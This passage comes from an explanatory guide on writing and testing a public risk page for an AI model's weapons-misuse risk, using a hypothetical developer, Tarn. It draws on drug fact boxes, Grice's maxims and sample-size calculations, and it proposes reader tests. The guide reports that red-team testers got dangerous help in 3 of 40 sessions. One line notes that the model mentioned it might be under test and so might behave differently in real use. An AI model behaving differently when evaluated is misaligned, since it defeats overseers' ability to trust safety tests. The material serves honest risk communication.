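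Numbers can also make evidence seem stronger. *Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone* (Krishnamurti, White and colleagues, 2025) compared a one-page leaflet proposed by the US drug regulator, the FDA, with a version that added figures for risks and benefits. The study randomly assigned 311 participants to one of these or to the manufacturer's longer leaflet. Those who saw the added figures answered an average of 6.3 out of 7 general questions correctly, compared with 5.4 for the FDA's version, and found the page just as readable. But they also rated the scientific evidence as stronger (4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.65). That may be fair for an approved drug, but on Tarn's page, figures from 40 testers could make weak evidence look strong, so the page also has to describe the quality of the evidence.

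Schwartz and Woloshin owned shares in Informulary, a company they had founded, and Brick and colleagues suspect that some studies with disappointing results were never published. The format also suits drugs better than catastrophes, because nobody can run a trial that compares the world with Tarn 4 to the world without it. The useful parts for AI are the single page, the table, the absolute numbers and the plain notes on uncertainty.

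### A first draft of the page

| Heading | New text | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| What we claim | "Tarn 4 in our chat app gives people without scientific training no more help towards a chemical or biological weapon than a web search. We rate the remaining risk 'very low'. That is a judgement. We have no number for it, and it doesn't mean zero." | "The model", "anyone" and "a weapon" covered more than the evidence does |
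| What we tested | "We asked 40 outside testers to spend 20 hours each trying to get dangerous help. Separately, with the safeguards off, 30 people used the model to plan a weapon on paper, and 30 used only a web search." | "Extensive" described effort, and readers need to know what the testers did |
| What we found | "3 of the 40 testers got dangerous help. The plans made with the model scored 31 out of 100, and the others 27. These tests can't show whether anyone could really build a weapon." | The old sentence hid the failures and treated a test result as if it measured real harm |
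| What we didn't test | "We didn't test trained scientists, groups working for months, or languages other than English. We have repaired the three weaknesses but haven't tested the repairs." | People tend to assume that evidence is good unless someone tells them otherwise |
| How sure we are | "Our evidence about determined attackers is weak. Five of our seven assessors chose 'very low'. Two chose 'low', which is one step higher." | A rating alone doesn't show confidence, and the count stops two dissenters from looking like half the team |
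| Who checked | "A laboratory that we paid watched the 40 testers and checked the count. It did not judge our rating. No government agency has approved the model." | Readers could mistake a check of the count for approval of the rating |
| What would change our rating | "By 30 June, 40 new testers will try again. If even one gets dangerous help, we will raise our rating to 'low' on this page." | Outsiders can check whether the company keeps a dated promise |
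| What you can do | "This risk comes from what other people might do, so checking your own answers won't reduce it. If the app gives you dangerous instructions, report them to us and don't pass them on. This page covers one model, not the risk from AI as a whole." | Bystanders and voters need different advice from users |

The promise in the seventh row is strict for a reason. If the repairs did nothing, about 7.5% of testers (3 in 40) could still succeed. The chance that at least one of 40 new testers would do so is

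1 − 0.925⁴⁰ ≈ 0.96

If Tarn raised its rating only after three successes, it would have a 41% chance of keeping the old rating even though the repairs had failed.

### Checking the draft against Grice's maxims

The philosopher Paul Grice described rules that people follow when they cooperate in a conversation. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, suggest using his four maxims to judge how well someone communicates a safety claim:

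- **Quantity:** give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** don't say what you believe is false or lack adequate evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** avoid obscure or ambiguous wording, and be brief and orderly.

The first row of the draft breaks the maxim of quality. The company can't say that Tarn 4 gives "no more help" than a web search, because the study was too small to rule out a difference of 12 points. The company could more accurately say, "We found no clear sign that Tarn 4 gives people without scientific training more help than a web search, but our study was too small to rule it out."

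By the maxim of quantity, the draft is right to omit the 2,000 refused questions, because they are among the weakest evidence but would be the largest number on the page. But it should add this sentence: "In 9 of the 40 sessions, the model's output mentioned that the session might be a test, so the model may behave differently in real use."

The scores of 31 and 27 fail on relation because a reader can't tell whether 31 is dangerous. "Specialists thought none of the 60 plans would work" is more useful. The word "safeguards" fails on manner because it is obscure, so the page should say "the filters that block dangerous answers" instead.

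Kaas and Habli consider relevance the most important of the four maxims, and what is relevant depends on who is listening. In one of their examples, a patient asks how a doctor can be sure that an AI system will correctly predict when to remove a breathing tube. The doctor replies that there are always risks, but that the system only assists her and agrees with her clinical judgement, and that she is confident it will get it right. Kaas and Habli think this answer satisfies the maxims for a patient without technical training.

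The example also shows a weakness in Kaas and Habli's proposal, because a doctor with a much less accurate system could give the same answer. They assume that the safety claim is true and that the speaker aims to persuade the listener of it, so their best exchange is the one that persuades most efficiently. The public needs a page that is also useful when the claim is weak. The proposal's examples are also conversations, in which a dissatisfied patient can ask another question. Readers of a web page can't, so the writer has to find out their questions beforehand.

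Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin use the same four maxims and add a fifth, proven effectiveness, which means communicators should test a text before distributing it widely.

### Public AI-risk tools that people have tried

Researchers have tested a few tools for explaining AI risk to the public. Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (*Atlas of AI Risks*, 2024) built an interactive map of 138 uses of facial recognition, with the risks, benefits and precautions for each. They first asked 40 people what such a tool should do, then compared the map with a view of an existing incident database in a study of 140 people. Participants found the map easier to use, better looking and more balanced, but these ratings don't show whether they understood the risks correctly. A language model wrote the map's contents, and reviewers accepted 93% of the risks and 82% of the benefits.

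*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes a study that did measure understanding. Researchers redesigned the tables that show how often a model is right or wrong, putting the technical terms in context and adding a flow chart to show the reading direction. These changes significantly improved comprehension among non-experts. Tarn still needs to run its own tests, because none of these tools explains the risk that remains after a safety case.

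### Ten people reading aloud

The first test is inexpensive and needs about ten people from the intended audience. One at a time, they read the draft aloud and say what they are thinking as they go. The interviewer asks them to put each part in their own words and doesn't explain anything. The team then rewrites whatever confused the readers, has technical experts check that the simpler wording is still accurate, and repeats the test with new readers.

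By the formula used for the mental models interviews, a phrase that confuses one reader in four has about a 94% chance of confusing at least one of ten test readers. A phrase that confuses one reader in 20 has a 60% chance of confusing none of them, so ten readings can't prove that a text is clear.

Readers can misread a phrase the writer thought was obvious. After Brick and colleagues' trial, 7.9% of the people who left comments wrote about sample size, often complaining that 100 or 1,000 people were too few. They had apparently taken "out of 100" as the size of the study rather than a way of stating the chance. On Tarn's page, 40 is the number of testers, and readers may make the opposite mistake of taking "3 of 40" as the chance that any criminal would succeed.

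Another 15% of commenters wrote about how well they had answered the questions, and many seemed distressed or tried to excuse a low score. Interviewers should therefore tell people at the start that the questions are testing the page, not them.

Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin recommend writing at the reading level of an American 11- or 12-year-old. Many word processors can estimate reading level, which helps catch long sentences. The estimate can't replace testing with readers, who can easily misunderstand even a simple phrase like "very low risk".

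### Old text against new, with strong and weak evidence

The next test is a randomised comparison of the old sentence and the new page. To see whether readers respond to the evidence, Tarn should also write a page for an invented stronger file. In that file, none of 400 testers got dangerous help, trained scientists and other languages were included, and a laboratory that Tarn didn't pay agreed with the rating. This gives four groups:

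| | Weak evidence file | Strong evidence file |
|---|---|---|
| Old sentence | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| New page | Group 3 | Group 4 |

As in the two-case test described earlier, groups 1 and 2 read the same words, groups 3 and 4 read different pages, and trust should be higher in group 4 than in group 3. At the end, the researchers must tell everyone which file was real.

The new page will obviously do better than the old sentence on facts the sentence omits, as the drug facts box did against small print. To find out whether the table itself helps, Tarn needs another group that reads the same facts in paragraphs.

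People should be able to look at the text while they answer, since the aim is to find out whether they can use it and not how well they remember it. These questions suit the weak file:

| What it tests | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gist | Did the tests show that nobody can get dangerous help from this model? | No |
| Numbers | Of the 40 people who tried to get dangerous help, how many succeeded? | 3 |
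| What the evidence doesn't show | Do the tests show how much help a trained scientist could get? | No |
| Applying it to a new case | In May, the company connects the model to the internet. Do the March results show that the new version is equally safe? | No |

Three of the four answers are "no", so a suspicious reader could score well by answering "no" every time, without understanding the text. The full questionnaire needs some questions whose answer is "yes", such as whether the company has promised to repeat the test, and a "the text doesn't tell me" option.

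*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* suggests harder questions to ask readers. It proposes that executives who approve an AI system should show that they can reason about the safety case, explain it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise their view. These abilities matter for the public too, though nobody has yet taken the tests the paper describes. Researchers could ask readers which missing test worries them most, or whether one success in June should change the rating.

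The questions need a trial run too. Brick and colleagues tried theirs on 103 people and found them slightly too easy, so they added four questions, gave the multiple-choice ones an extra option and had people type some of the numbers.

### How many people the comparison needs

Suppose half of the people who read the old sentence answer the gist question correctly, and Tarn wants to detect an increase to 60%. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

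n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of correct answers. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% target. With 50% and 60%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 384

A slightly more exact calculation gives 388, so Tarn should plan for about 390 people per group, or 1,560 across all four. To detect a rise from 50% to 55%, it would need about 1,560 people in each group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

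The two-case trust measure needs its own calculation because it compares two differences. If changes in trust on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25 points, and Tarn wants to detect a 10-point advantage for the new page, the number per group is

n = 7.84 × 4 × 25² ÷ 10² = 196

so 390 is more than enough. A follow-up survey would need more people at the start, because some won't come back. Brick and colleagues lost 28% of their participants in six weeks. At that rate, Tarn would have to recruit about 540 per group to have 390 left.

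### Deciding beforehand what counts as failure

If Tarn asks enough questions, one will probably favour the new page by luck. Tarn should therefore choose its main question and write down what would count as failure before it sees any answers. Brick and colleagues registered their plan in advance. They reviewed ten earlier papers on fact boxes, in which nobody had specified the statistical tests beforehand and every experiment reported better results for the box.

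An improvement over the old sentence isn't enough either. If correct answers to the gist question rise from 50% to 60%, the page has helped, but four readers in ten still misunderstand the main point. Tarn could commit itself to rewriting the page if any of these things happens:

- Fewer than 80% of group 3 know that the tests didn't rule out dangerous help.
- Group 3's share of correct answers on that question isn't at least 10 points higher than group 1's.
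- Readers of the new page trust the claim as much with the weak file as with the strong one.

The limits of 80% and 10 points are judgements, and another company might choose others. With 390 people, a measured share of 80% has a margin of error of about 4 points. A drop in average trust isn't on the list, because weak evidence should reduce trust. Tarn should publish the results even if the page fails, or outsiders will see only the tests that went well.

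### Headlines, translations and old pages

A page can pass every test and still mislead people once others start quoting it. A speaker at a workshop summarised in *Characterizing and Communicating Uncertainty in the Assessment of Benefits and Risks of Pharmaceutical Products* (US National Academies, 2014) pointed out that the FDA's press releases are often the media's main source for news about drugs. If Tarn's press release begins with "very low risk", newspapers may never mention the three testers who succeeded. A safer first sentence is "Three of 40 testers got dangerous help from Tarn 4, and its maker, which rates the weapons risk 'very low', hasn't yet tested its repairs." Tarn can check this sentence by showing it on its own to a few people and asking them the gist question. It could also ask some journalists to write headlines from the page and see which conditions they leave out.

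Official documents can already lack conditions when journalists first see them. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that US labels for new cancer drugs included fewer than half of the uncertainties that the regulator's reviewers thought important. Before publication, someone who worked on the safety case should compare the public statement with the assessors' list of doubts and explain each omission.

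Translation can change a claim's meaning. The German word "sicher" can mean safe, secure or certain, so a careless translator could turn a modest statement about safety into a guarantee. A second translator can translate the text back into English to expose such errors, and a few native speakers should read the translation aloud, as the first ten people did with the original. A translation may also need different content. Tarn tested only in English, so the German page should begin its list of gaps with "We have not tested this model in German."

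Even a well-written page goes out of date. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) criticizes the system cards it examined for omitting security and safety incidents that the developer had fixed in the current release. It calls for "living" cards that record updates and repaired hazards with each release, as software change logs do.

In medicine, outdated reassurance can last for years. The FDA approved the drug Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births because it raised the level of a hormone. A later trial found that it didn't reduce premature births, but the FDA didn't withdraw its approval until 2023. Wang and colleagues also note that the FDA's public summaries of drug trials include only the studies behind the first approval, not later trials.

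Tarn's page should show the model version, the date of the tests and the page's expiry date. A named employee should have to review it whenever the model or its filters change, an incident occurs or an outside tester reports a problem. The company should keep old versions online with a list of changes, so readers can see whether a rating changed and why. If nobody has reviewed the page by 30 June, the website should automatically replace the rating with a notice: "This assessment has expired. We have not yet confirmed that it still applies."

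Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin advise tracking how people respond over time, because people may need a new text when their beliefs change. After a widely reported incident at another company, for example, readers might first want to know whether the same thing could happen with Tarn 4. The team can repeat the gist question with a new sample every few months and count how many people find the page.
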